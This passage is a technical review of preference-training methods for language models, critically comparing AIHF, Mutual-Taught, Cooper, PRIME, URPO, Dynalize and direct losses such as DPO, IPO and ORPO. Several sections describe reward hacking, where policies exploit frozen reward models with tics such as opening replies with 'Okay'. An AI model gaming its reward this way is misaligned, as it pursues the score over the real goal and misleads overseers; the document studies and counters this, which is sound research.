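Li and colleagues trained Pythia models on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. They used 10,000 chosen responses as demonstrations and other pairs as preference data. The reward model was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the final answers. The table gives the average scores for a 1-billion-parameter policy.

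| Method | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| IPO | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SPIN (no pairs) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Two-stage | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF's lead is much larger than the reported spread, which is at most 0.16 for every entry. The explicit reward and the alternating updates seem to matter, since both simplified versions perform much worse. Doubling the number of pairs helped the two-stage method considerably but barely helped AIHF, so most of AIHF's advantage probably came from the demonstrations.

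The AIHF paper refers to the "top 10k" chosen responses without explaining how they were ranked. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, a largely overlapping team picked the 10,000 responses that scored highest under the same 7-billion-parameter reward model that later judged the results. If the AIHF demonstrations were selected the same way, the test favoured methods that stay close to them.

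The team's robot-control experiments were designed with a similar imbalance. Demonstrations came from high-quality behaviour, while the preference pairs compared low-quality with medium-quality behaviour. On a hopping task, the demonstrations scored 3,560 on average and the preferred examples 3,025. AIHF started from a random policy and still beat the two-stage method, which started from a policy trained on the demonstrations. A test with poor demonstrations and good comparisons would have been more informative, because joint fitting should do worse there, based on the static example.

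### Experiments with 7-billion-parameter models

For larger models, Li and colleagues combined 61,100 pairs from UltraFeedback with 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat, a set of machine-generated dialogues. They started from a Mistral model already trained with SFT, the same one used in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*. The table gives both papers' average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with slashes separating successive rounds.

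| Method | AIHF paper | SPAC paper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Zephyr | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| SPIN | 60.4 | 62.7 / 62.3 / 60.6 |
| IPO | 62.1 | – |
| DPO | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Direct AIHF | 64.3 | – |
| Self-Play AIHF | 64.5 | – |
| AIHF | 64.8 | – |
| SPAC | – | 63.1 / 64.4 / 64.5 |

AIHF leads DPO by 1.6 points, and more than half of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. DPO's own gain over the starting model differs by about as much between the two papers, at 3.7 points in the AIHF paper and 1.9 in the SPAC paper.

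Direct AIHF's scores are another reason for caution. It averaged 63.5 with a demonstration weight of 0.01, 63.8 with 0.001 and 64.3 with 0.0001. At a weight of zero the method is DPO, which scored 63.2, so the scores should approach 63.2 as the weight shrinks, but they move away from it. Unless the score changes abruptly at weights below 0.0001, about a point of Direct AIHF's lead over DPO must come from other differences between the runs or from chance.

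The comparison also lacks a proper two-stage baseline. Li and colleagues treat Zephyr as the RLHF model, but its developers trained it with DPO. For the AIHF run, Li and colleagues lacked the hardware for PPO, so they sampled several answers to each prompt from the policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. To isolate the benefit of joint fitting, they would have needed to run the same procedure with a reward model trained only on preference pairs.

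They did make that comparison for the reward models themselves, on RewardBench. DPO's chat score below is the value implied by its published average.

| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, implicit | 37.5% | 55.9% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Explicit, pairs only | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Explicit, AIHF | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

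Demonstrations improved reasoning by 7.5 points and made little difference elsewhere. DPO's chat score is worse than guessing. This is unusually poor even for an implicit reward and suggests a problem with that run or its scoring.

Zeng and colleagues report that, for this AIHF reward, the rejected responses for the demonstrations came from the starting model, not from a policy that changed along with the reward. The gain in reasoning is therefore evidence for adding demonstrations to a reward model's training data, but it is not a test of the alternating updates.

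### Demonstrations without preference labels

Zeng and colleagues also compared SPIN with inverse reinforcement learning on UltraChat alone. The latter trains an explicit reward to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers, then trains the policy on that reward. Both methods started from the same Mistral SFT model. The scores are from MT-Bench, out of ten.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
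|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Inverse method, round 1 | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Inverse method, round 2 | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, the difference is small and comes entirely from the second turn. The explicit reward's main advantage is that training stayed stable for another round. SPIN's collapse is atypical, and the training settings are a likely cause, because SPIN's second round improved the leaderboard score in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* and lowered it only slightly in the SPAC paper.

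There is better evidence that a policy can learn something from its own samples that it doesn't learn from SFT. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li and colleagues trained Pythia models using only the chosen responses from Anthropic-HH, then compared the likelihoods the models gave to chosen and rejected responses. On average, the SFT model gave the rejected responses a higher likelihood, while IRFT and its explicit-reward version, RFT, gave the chosen ones a higher likelihood.

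RFT is supposed to alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, but in these experiments the team trained the reward over the whole dataset and then trained the policy once. The paper's convergence bound for $T$ rounds of $K$ reward updates is proportional to $1/\sqrt{TK}+1/T$. With a single round, the second term is 1 no matter how large $K$ is, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the procedure the team ran converges. The team also acknowledges that the theory doesn't establish which policy the method converges to.

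### Who ran the tests, and what joint training costs

The developers of AIHF ran all the comparisons that include it. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues does not independently confirm the results, because five of its nine authors also worked on AIHF and it reports the same RewardBench figures.

Learning an explicit reward takes substantially more computation and memory. When the reward model and policy are the same size, *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* estimates that RFT takes as much computation as two SFT runs, plus the time to generate an answer to every training prompt. At its peak, RFT needs enough memory to train one model while keeping another ready to run. IRFT takes one SFT run plus generation and needs no more memory than SFT. Full AIHF repeats the reinforcement learning and the sampling in every round. At 7 billion parameters, it scored only 0.5 points above Direct AIHF,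 which needs neither, so the evidence that the extra computation is worthwhile comes mainly from the small-model results.

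## Updating a reward model while the policy changes

In the two-stage method, the policy trains against a frozen reward model. As the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model learned from, it can exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. AIHF and most other joint methods address this problem by correcting the reward model, but their corrections differ. AIHF compares the policy's current responses with a fixed set of demonstrations.

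In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against frozen reward models fitted to human preferences, once for counselling and once for short stories. The reward kept rising for all 200 steps, but the score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37, and the score on a creative writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

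### Treating newer answers as better

Mutual-Taught, the method of Shi and colleagues, retrains the reward model without any new human labels:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy and score them with the current reward model.
2. Label the shortest response with an above-average score as chosen, and the lowest-scoring response as rejected.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO, using its previous version as the reference model.
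4. On other prompts, sample one response from the new policy and one from the old, and label the new one as better.
5. Discard pairs in which the reward model scores the new response far below the old one, and train the reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss.

"Far below" means lower by at least one standard deviation of the old policy's scores. Shi and colleagues also mix in pairs labelled by the original reward model and restart from that model at each update.

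The new signal is the assumption that training has improved the policy. A short calculation shows how little this assumption adds in an ideal case. Suppose the two responses in step 4 are independent samples and step 5 discards nothing. Among the pairs that contain responses $a$ and $b$, the share in which $a$ gets the better label is

$$\frac{\pi_t(a)\,\pi_{t-1}(b)}{\pi_t(a)\,\pi_{t-1}(b)+\pi_t(b)\,\pi_{t-1}(a)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_{t-1}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_t(b)}{\pi_{t-1}(b)}\Big)$$

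where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the old policy and $\pi_t$ the new one. A reward model free to take any values would therefore learn the log-ratio of the new policy to the old, which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor beta. If step 3 had found the best policy for the old reward, that log-ratio would be the old reward again, on a different scale.

In the small case, if the policy's probabilities for A, B and C move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the labels favour A in 64% of the pairs containing A and B. If likelihood displacement moves the probabilities to (0.4, 0.05, 0.55) instead, the labels favour C in 77% of the pairs containing A and C, regardless of C's quality. Any real improvement in the reward must come from ways in which training departs from the ideal case, such as the filter or how the two networks generalise.

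Shi and colleagues did find an improvement when they compared Mutual-Taught with repeated DPO under a frozen reward model. They started from a Llama policy and a reward model, each with 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy round | Frozen reward | Mutual-Taught |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 43.4% | 54.1% |
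| 3 | 47.2% | – |

The comparison overstates the benefit of updating the reward. Both runs used the original reward model in the first round, yet Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead. Other differences, such as its higher learning rate, must explain that part of the lead.

A cleaner test used the successive reward models to train a different policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with one round of DPO each time. Its win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the reward model updated once and 46.8% with it updated twice. The improvement in the reward model therefore carried over to another policy.

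The labels that favour newer responses seem to matter most. When Shi and colleagues retrained the reward model only on pairs that the original reward model had labelled, the policy scored 6.3 points lower than with the mixture and lost most of its lead over the frozen reward. Keeping only the new labels that the old reward model confidently agreed with also lowered the policy's win rate, so some of the labels that contradict the old reward evidently correct it.

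On RewardBench, two updates raised the reward model's average score from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while the other categories ended within 1.2 points of their starting scores. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy's strength at reasoning, which makes comparisons between its versions more reliable in that category.

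### Checking the reward against known answers

Cooper retrains the reward model at every step, using mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model scores the policy's response, given the question and the reference answer. The policy learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

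To update the reward model, Cooper picks a response that a rule-based program, Math-Verify, accepts as correct. Another language model rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the answer is wrong. The two versions form a pair for the Bradley-Terry loss. Math-Verify suits this job because 96% of the answers it accepted in a test reported in *Cooper* were correct, although it recognised only 63% of all correct answers.

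The next table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward during training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

For Qwen, the paper reports averages of 54.9 for the starting model and 38.9 for the frozen reward, but averaging the five scores gives the lower figures shown in the table.

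The frozen reward model ruined both policies. Its scores climbed to nearly the maximum of 1 during training, while Cooper's stayed around 0.5. This is strong evidence that updating the reward model is better than relying on a frozen one. However, Math-Verify alone came within about half a point of Cooper, so there is little evidence that a learned reward adds much where a program can check the answers. No experiment added Math-Verify's result to the frozen reward, which would separate the effect of the updates from the effect of the answer key.

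It is unclear how the updates stop the exploitation. The rejected responses are altered versions of correct ones, so the wrong answers that fool the reward model never enter its training data. Its accuracy on a fixed test set also stayed near 89.7% during training. Accuracy on ordinary responses is evidently a poor measure of how easily a policy can exploit a reward model.

### PRIME's likelihood-based reward

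PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), also relies on checkable outcomes, but its reward has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. A second language model $\pi_\phi$ supplies the likelihoods, separately from the policy. The reason for this choice is that a log-ratio splits into one term per token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

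*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that a model trained only on whether final answers are right also scores each step of the reasoning. It also found that extra training on step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset brought no further improvement.

In each round, the policy writes several responses to every prompt, and a checker labels each response as correct ($\ell=1$) or incorrect ($\ell=0$). The reward model then minimises

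$$-\ell\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\phi(x,y)\big)-(1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_\phi(x,y))\big)$$

where $\hat r_\phi$ is the log-ratio above. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the policy's update combines the token rewards with the checker's verdict and uses the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline.

PRIME learns from outcome labels on single responses, not from preference pairs. Its loss depends on the level of the reward as well as on differences between rewards, which creates a problem that DPO doesn't have. In the small case, suppose A is the only correct answer. The model's probability of producing A starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so A's implicit reward can't exceed $\beta\log 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the estimated probability that A is correct can never exceed 52%, though the estimates for B and C can fall towards zero. The reward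 can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones without accurately estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) lists weak generalisation as a drawback of this kind of reward, citing experiments by Lin et al. and Razin et al., but counts its online updates, which take little compute, as an advantage worth keeping. The updates probably make the drawback less serious, because the reward model mainly has to score responses from the current policy, and it has just trained on such responses. The checker's result also remains part of the reward, so errors in the learned part can't fully determine the reward.

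### One network that writes and grades

In URPO, Lu and colleagues train a single network to write answers and grade them. They turn preference data into grading exercises, in which the network scores responses with a known ranking. Its reward is Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

$$\tau=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}\big((s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $s_i$ is the score the network wrote for response $i$, and $g_i$ is higher for better responses. Suppose three responses are numbered from best to worst, and the network writes scores of 8, 5 and 6 for them. It has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the reward is (2 − 1)/3, about 0.33. With a single preference pair, the reward is 1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for a tie.

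Each training batch mixes these exercises with open-ended instructions and with mathematics and coding problems that a program checks. For each open-ended instruction, GRPO uses the network's scores for eight of its own answers. The first 100 steps leave out these instructions so that the network learns to grade before GRPO relies on its scores for them. A remaining mismatch is that Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, while the spacing between them affects how much more GRPO reinforces one open-ended answer than another.

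Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO, which they ran with each of two separately trained, frozen reward models. One outputs a number, and the other writes its scores as URPO does. All runs in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model.

| Judge of open-ended answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| Frozen, outputs a number | 36.40 | 32.08 |
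| Frozen, writes scores | 42.24 | 32.66 |
| URPO | 44.84 | 35.66 |

URPO also led on AlpacaEval 2 when training started from two other base models, though it was 0.2 points behind on mathematics for one of them. The method needs a capable base model. Training collapsed with the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version with extra training on reasoning.

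URPO's other headline result is a RewardBench score of 85.15, against 83.55 for the frozen model that writes scores. It comes from a different run that used preference data and reasoning problems but no open-ended instructions. The network never graded its own answers in that run, and it scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval 2. The result therefore shows that training on reasoning problems can improve a judge, but not whether self-grading can.

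The frozen reward models were also trained without reasoning problems, so comparing them with URPO doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. A frozen copy of URPO's own network, taken after the first 100 steps, would have been a better control.

### Copying an explicit reward into the policy

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, connect an explicit reward $r$ to the policy's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ directly. They first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its margins:

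$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)-\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

This loss is the same as IPO's if every chosen response has a reward of one and every rejected response has a reward of zero. A trained reward model instead sets a separate target for each pair. The target is finite even when the pair has only one label, unlike in DPO.

Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, provided that the pairs cover all possible responses. In the small case, with rewards of (1, 0, 0) and beta at 1, training on pairs that include C gives the best policy, which is about (0.73, 0.16, 0.11). If the data contain only A and B, the loss fixes the odds between them but does not determine the probability of C, as in DPO. Extra pairs are easy to add, however, because the reward model can score them without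 human labels.

The explicit reward stays fixed, so only the policy's implicit reward changes. To guard against errors in a single reward model, Fisch and colleagues also trained five, each on data with a different preference for length. In each batch, the policy moves towards whichever reward model its implicit reward matches best. The training also includes a penalty that amounts to SFT on the reference model's own outputs.

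They present this as finding the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model. The two are equivalent only if the set of reward models includes every mixture of its members. If the set contains just two reward models that are exact opposites, the safest policy is the reference model, because any change that raises average reward under one lowers it under the other. Training against either reward model alone would lead to a different policy.

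In the tests, a reward model labelled the summaries in place of human judges, and it tended to prefer longer text. When the training data favoured shorter summaries, or neither length, all the distilled versions beat DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data the benefit was small. The version with five reward models won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, while the version with one reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

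DRDO, from *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), trains the policy on a stronger reward model's scores and the preference labels in a single stage, without a reference model. The scores can be computed before training, so this reward doesn't adapt to the policy either. Both methods avoid searching for high-scoring responses during training, which makes reinforcement learning prone to reward hacking, but they can't correct a reward model that was wrong from the start.

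### A critic that reads hidden states

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GANPO, which adds a critic that changes during training. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data and a generator learns to fool it. In GANPO, the "real" data are the reference model's final hidden states for the responses in the preference pairs, and the "generated" data are the policy's hidden states for the same responses.

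The first of two discriminators learns to score three sets of hidden states in this order, from highest to lowest: the reference model's for chosen responses, the policy's for chosen responses, and the reference model's for rejected responses. The second learns the corresponding order for rejected responses. After each discriminator update, the policy takes a step that lowers the DPO or SimPO loss and makes its hidden states harder to distinguish from the reference model's.

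The critic is therefore closer to a KL penalty than to a reward, since it pulls the policy towards the reference model even where the policy has improved. Its only new input is the policy's changing hidden states, because the responses and labels are fixed. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO, the choice of critic had these effects on AlpacaEval 2:

| Critic | Length-adjusted win rate |
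|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 27.79% |
| Fixed, squared error | 27.03% |
| Trained, small network | 27.52% |
| Trained, Transformer | 29.69% |

Neither a fixed critic nor a trained critic with a simple network helped. The gain may come as much from the Transformer's ability to process the whole sequence as from the updates. Separating the two effects would require testing a frozen Transformer critic.

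Jiang and colleagues also used the discriminator to score responses sampled with very high randomness. Its scores had correlations of 0.59 and 0.52 with those of a strong reward model, compared with 0.14 and −0.50 for a reward model trained on the same preference data. Text sampled this way is often incoherent, so the discriminator may be able to judge it just by recognising text that resembles the reference model's. The result is weaker evidence of how well it chooses between two fluent answers.

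### Can policy and reward agree on a mistake?

If the policy and the reward model learn only from each other, an error can pass back and forth with nothing to correct it. The two may then agree more and more while the responses get worse.

Mutual-Taught is the most vulnerable of these methods because it gets no outside labels after the start. Shi and colleagues ran a longer version with four policy rounds on smaller portions of data. In each round, the reward model compared the new policy's responses with those of the previous policy, and AlpacaEval 2 provided an outside check.

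| Round | Win rate over previous policy, by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still scored the new policy higher than the previous one, but the outside judge rated it lower. Another reward update would have labelled these worse responses as better than the earlier ones. Self-labelling with DPO's implicit reward also stopped helping after three rounds.

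Shi and colleagues avoid the fourth round with a rule that stops training when the reward model's win rate falls below 60%. The rule worked here, but it depends on the reward model giving lower scores as quality falls. Cooper's frozen reward model gave nearly perfect scores to a failing policy, so the rule would miss that kind of failure.

The convergence proof for Mutual-Taught doesn't address biased automatic labels either, because it assumes the labels are unbiased. It also measures progress by the average reward, which can rise just because the reward model adds the same amount to every score.

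In URPO's experiments, a model trained on reasoning problems and open-ended instructions but no preference data scored 62.39 on RewardBench, only slightly above the base model's 57.22. Adding preference data raised the score to about 85. The preference labels tie the model's general grading skill to outside judgements, but they cover old responses, and nothing checks the grades the model gives its own newest open-ended answers. The AlpacaEval gain suggests that the lack of a check did no serious harm over the length of training Lu and colleagues used.

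Cooper and PRIME are better protected because each update uses new verdicts on the policy's current responses, from a source that neither the policy nor the reward model controls. This works only when a program can check the answers.

### Retraining once and adding penalties

Baldo and colleagues tried correcting a reward model's known weaknesses and starting again in their experiment on counselling, a task without checkable answers, but the new policy exploited the corrected model too, mostly in different ways. They had retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones, each contrasting a response that showed a known exploit with one that didn't. Its accuracy on the test set barely changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after).

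This was a single correction before a new run, so it doesn't rule out frequent retraining as the policy changes. The chosen responses in the new pairs also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, which may have preserved some of its other errors.

Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and changes the total reward around it:

$$r_{\mathrm{total}}(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

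Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can add to a list a description of one new behaviour that the reward model seems to overrate. A smaller model then checks every response for each behaviour $j$ on the list, and $h_j$ is one if the behaviour is present and zero otherwise. A behaviour leaves the list once the policy stops showing it. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the experiments.

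The policy ended with a MindEval score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 under the frozen reward alone, and a creative writing score of 60.5, compared with 54.8. GLM 5.2 also judged MindEval, so it could have favoured a policy trained on its own criticisms. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the MindEval gap was slightly larger, at 4.06 to 3.54.

Dynalize suggests that fresh outside judgement matters more than updating the reward model's weights. That judgement comes from other language models, so any flaw they miss is not penalised. The method also penalises an exploit only after it has appeared. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose just as it had without penalties until GLM 5.2 wrote a penalty for it.

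## Experiments comparing the direct losses

Most of the differences between DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO disappear when researchers tune them to a similar degree and start them from the same SFT model. Developers of a new direct method usually credit its score or loss for any improvement over DPO, but they also tend to change the training stages, learning rate and beta.

The early claims were stronger. In 2024, Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ORPO. It won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr, a DPO model built on the same base. Zephyr had also gone through a separate SFT stage on other data, so the two models differed in more than their loss. *SimPO* reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests scored by a judge model.

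*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that CPO and KTO did not beat DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and noted that *SimPO* had reported the same. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.

### Giving every method an SFT stage

The most thorough comparison comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They began with two one-stage methods, ORPO and ASFT, which start from a base model and add an SFT term to the preference loss. ASFT uses ORPO's log-odds but gives each response its own term:

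$$-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

Here $s$ is a response's log-odds and $p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. ASFT's preference loss is therefore per-token SFT on the chosen response plus an unlikelihood penalty on the rejected one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's preference loss can also be rewritten to include the SFT loss, and suspect the separate SFT term is redundant. The algebra is right, but the rewritten loss contains another term that can offset the SFT loss. In the earlier worked pair, $p$ is about 0.30 for the chosen response and 0.25 for the rejected one, and ORPO's preference loss is 0.56. If these probabilities fall to 0.10 and 0.01, the loss drops to 0.09 even though the chosen response has become less likely.

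Their experiment is better evidence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, using the chosen responses for SFT and the pairs of chosen and rejected responses for preference training.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ORPO, one stage | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
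| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| ASFT, one stage | 14.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

With its original recipe, ORPO scores almost nine points below DPO on the length-adjusted measure. It matches DPO when it has a separate SFT stage and no SFT term. Adding the stage while keeping the term didn't help, so the term itself seems to limit the policy's performance. Im and colleagues found something similar when they added an SFT term to DPO.

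The table also shows that adjusting for response length can change which method scores higher. DPO leads ORPO by 2.2 points before the adjustment, but ORPO leads by 0.7 points after it, a difference within the margin of error.

A further test varied the amount of SFT data. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score after SFT on 5–10% of UltraChat's 208,000 dialogues. With less data, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did best. At 3%, ASFT outscored ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest method with the full data.

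### Giving every method a beta

ORPO and ASFT have no equivalent of DPO's beta, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta that multiplies the log-odds before the sigmoid is applied. Compared with leaving beta at 1, tuning it raised the length-adjusted win rate of the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries written by a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. A comparison that tuned beta only for DPO would have made ASFT look far worse than it is.

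DPO can also be left untuned. Its usual beta is 0.1, but the best value in these experiments was 0.05 for summaries and between 0.003 and 0.01 for general chat. A new method that beats DPO on chat with beta at 0.1 may only have beaten a badly tuned baseline.

### Comparing responses or scoring them separately

After settling the stages and beta, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods. They call a loss pairwise if it depends on the margin between the two responses' scores, and pointwise if it separately raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. Two of the pointwise methods, NCA and APO-Zero, use DPO's log-ratio as their score.

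The table gives each method's best result. The summary column is the win rate against reference summaries, the chat columns are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics column is the average score on six tests with checkable answers.

| Method | Loss | Summaries, 3B Llama | Chat, 3B Llama | Chat, 8B Llama | Mathematics, 14B Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
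| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

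The four pairwise methods use three different scores, but their results on chat with the 8-billion-parameter model were within 1.5 points of one another. The pointwise methods' results were 5.1 points lower on average. The pairwise methods also did better with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. There was little or no difference between the two groups on summaries, on chat with the smaller Llama model, or on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

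The order within the pairwise group means very little. ORPO has the highest single score for the 8-billion-parameter model, but averaged over each method's three best settings, it is last of the four at 25.7%, behind DPO (26.2%), SimPO (27.0%) and IPO (27.1%). Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried ORPO at four learning rates for this model, but DPO at three and SimPO at one, and trying more settings gives a method more chances of a lucky best score.

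Changing the judge also changes the ranking of the pairwise methods. When the language model Kimi K2.5 scored the same models on MT-Bench, ORPO got 5.52 out of ten, DPO and SimPO each got 5.31, and IPO got 5.22. IPO fell from a close second to last. All four still beat every pointwise method.

### Why pointwise losses might do worse

If a chosen response has a score of 1 and a rejected one has a score of −1, the logistic pairwise loss is 0.13 and ASFT's pointwise loss is 0.63. Adding two to both scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged but raises the pointwise loss to 1.36. A pointwise loss therefore trains the model to correct the general level of the scores for each prompt, even when the ranking is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this takes up capacity that the model could use for harder pairs.

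Experiments tested the idea on tiny networks that learned to score artificial responses. When some prompts had a constant added to both of their responses, mid-sized networks ranked pairs less accurately with pointwise losses than with pairwise ones. The gap largely vanished in the smallest and largest networks, and it never appeared without the added constant. Results from language models partly supported the idea. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores varied more from prompt to prompt under pairwise losses, as predicted, but the smaller model's results were mixed.

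This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because it predicts a gap only on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, and no independent measure identifies those tasks.

Cal-DPO removed most of the likelihood displacement in Mouiche and Bahi's experiments, but here it scores 3.6 points lower than DPO on chat with the larger Llama model. This is another sign that keeping the chosen response's likelihood from falling can lower writing quality.

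### How much does the score matter?

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters most and the score is secondary. Their eight methods can't fully separate the two, because SimPO, ORPO and ASFT divide by length while the others don't. A cleaner test took two additional scores and put each into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. One came from AlphaPO, a method that reshapes SimPO's per-token score. The other was

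$$-\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

which follows from reversing the direction of the KL penalty. On mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points for AlphaPO's score and by 0.9 for the reversed-KL score.

However, the pairwise loss with the reversed-KL score reached only 28.4%, which is 4.4 points below DPO and below all four original pointwise methods. Changing the score made a bigger difference than changing the type of loss. The results support the narrower conclusion that DPO's log-ratio, SimPO's per-token likelihood and ORPO's log-odds work about equally well after tuning, but a poor score can still reduce performance considerably.

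### Dividing DPO's score by length

Developers of open models have mostly settled on a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In the worked pair, the log-ratios of +1 and −1 become +0.05 and −0.1, so the margin shrinks from 2 to 0.15. To compensate, the variant uses a beta of around 5 instead of 0.1.

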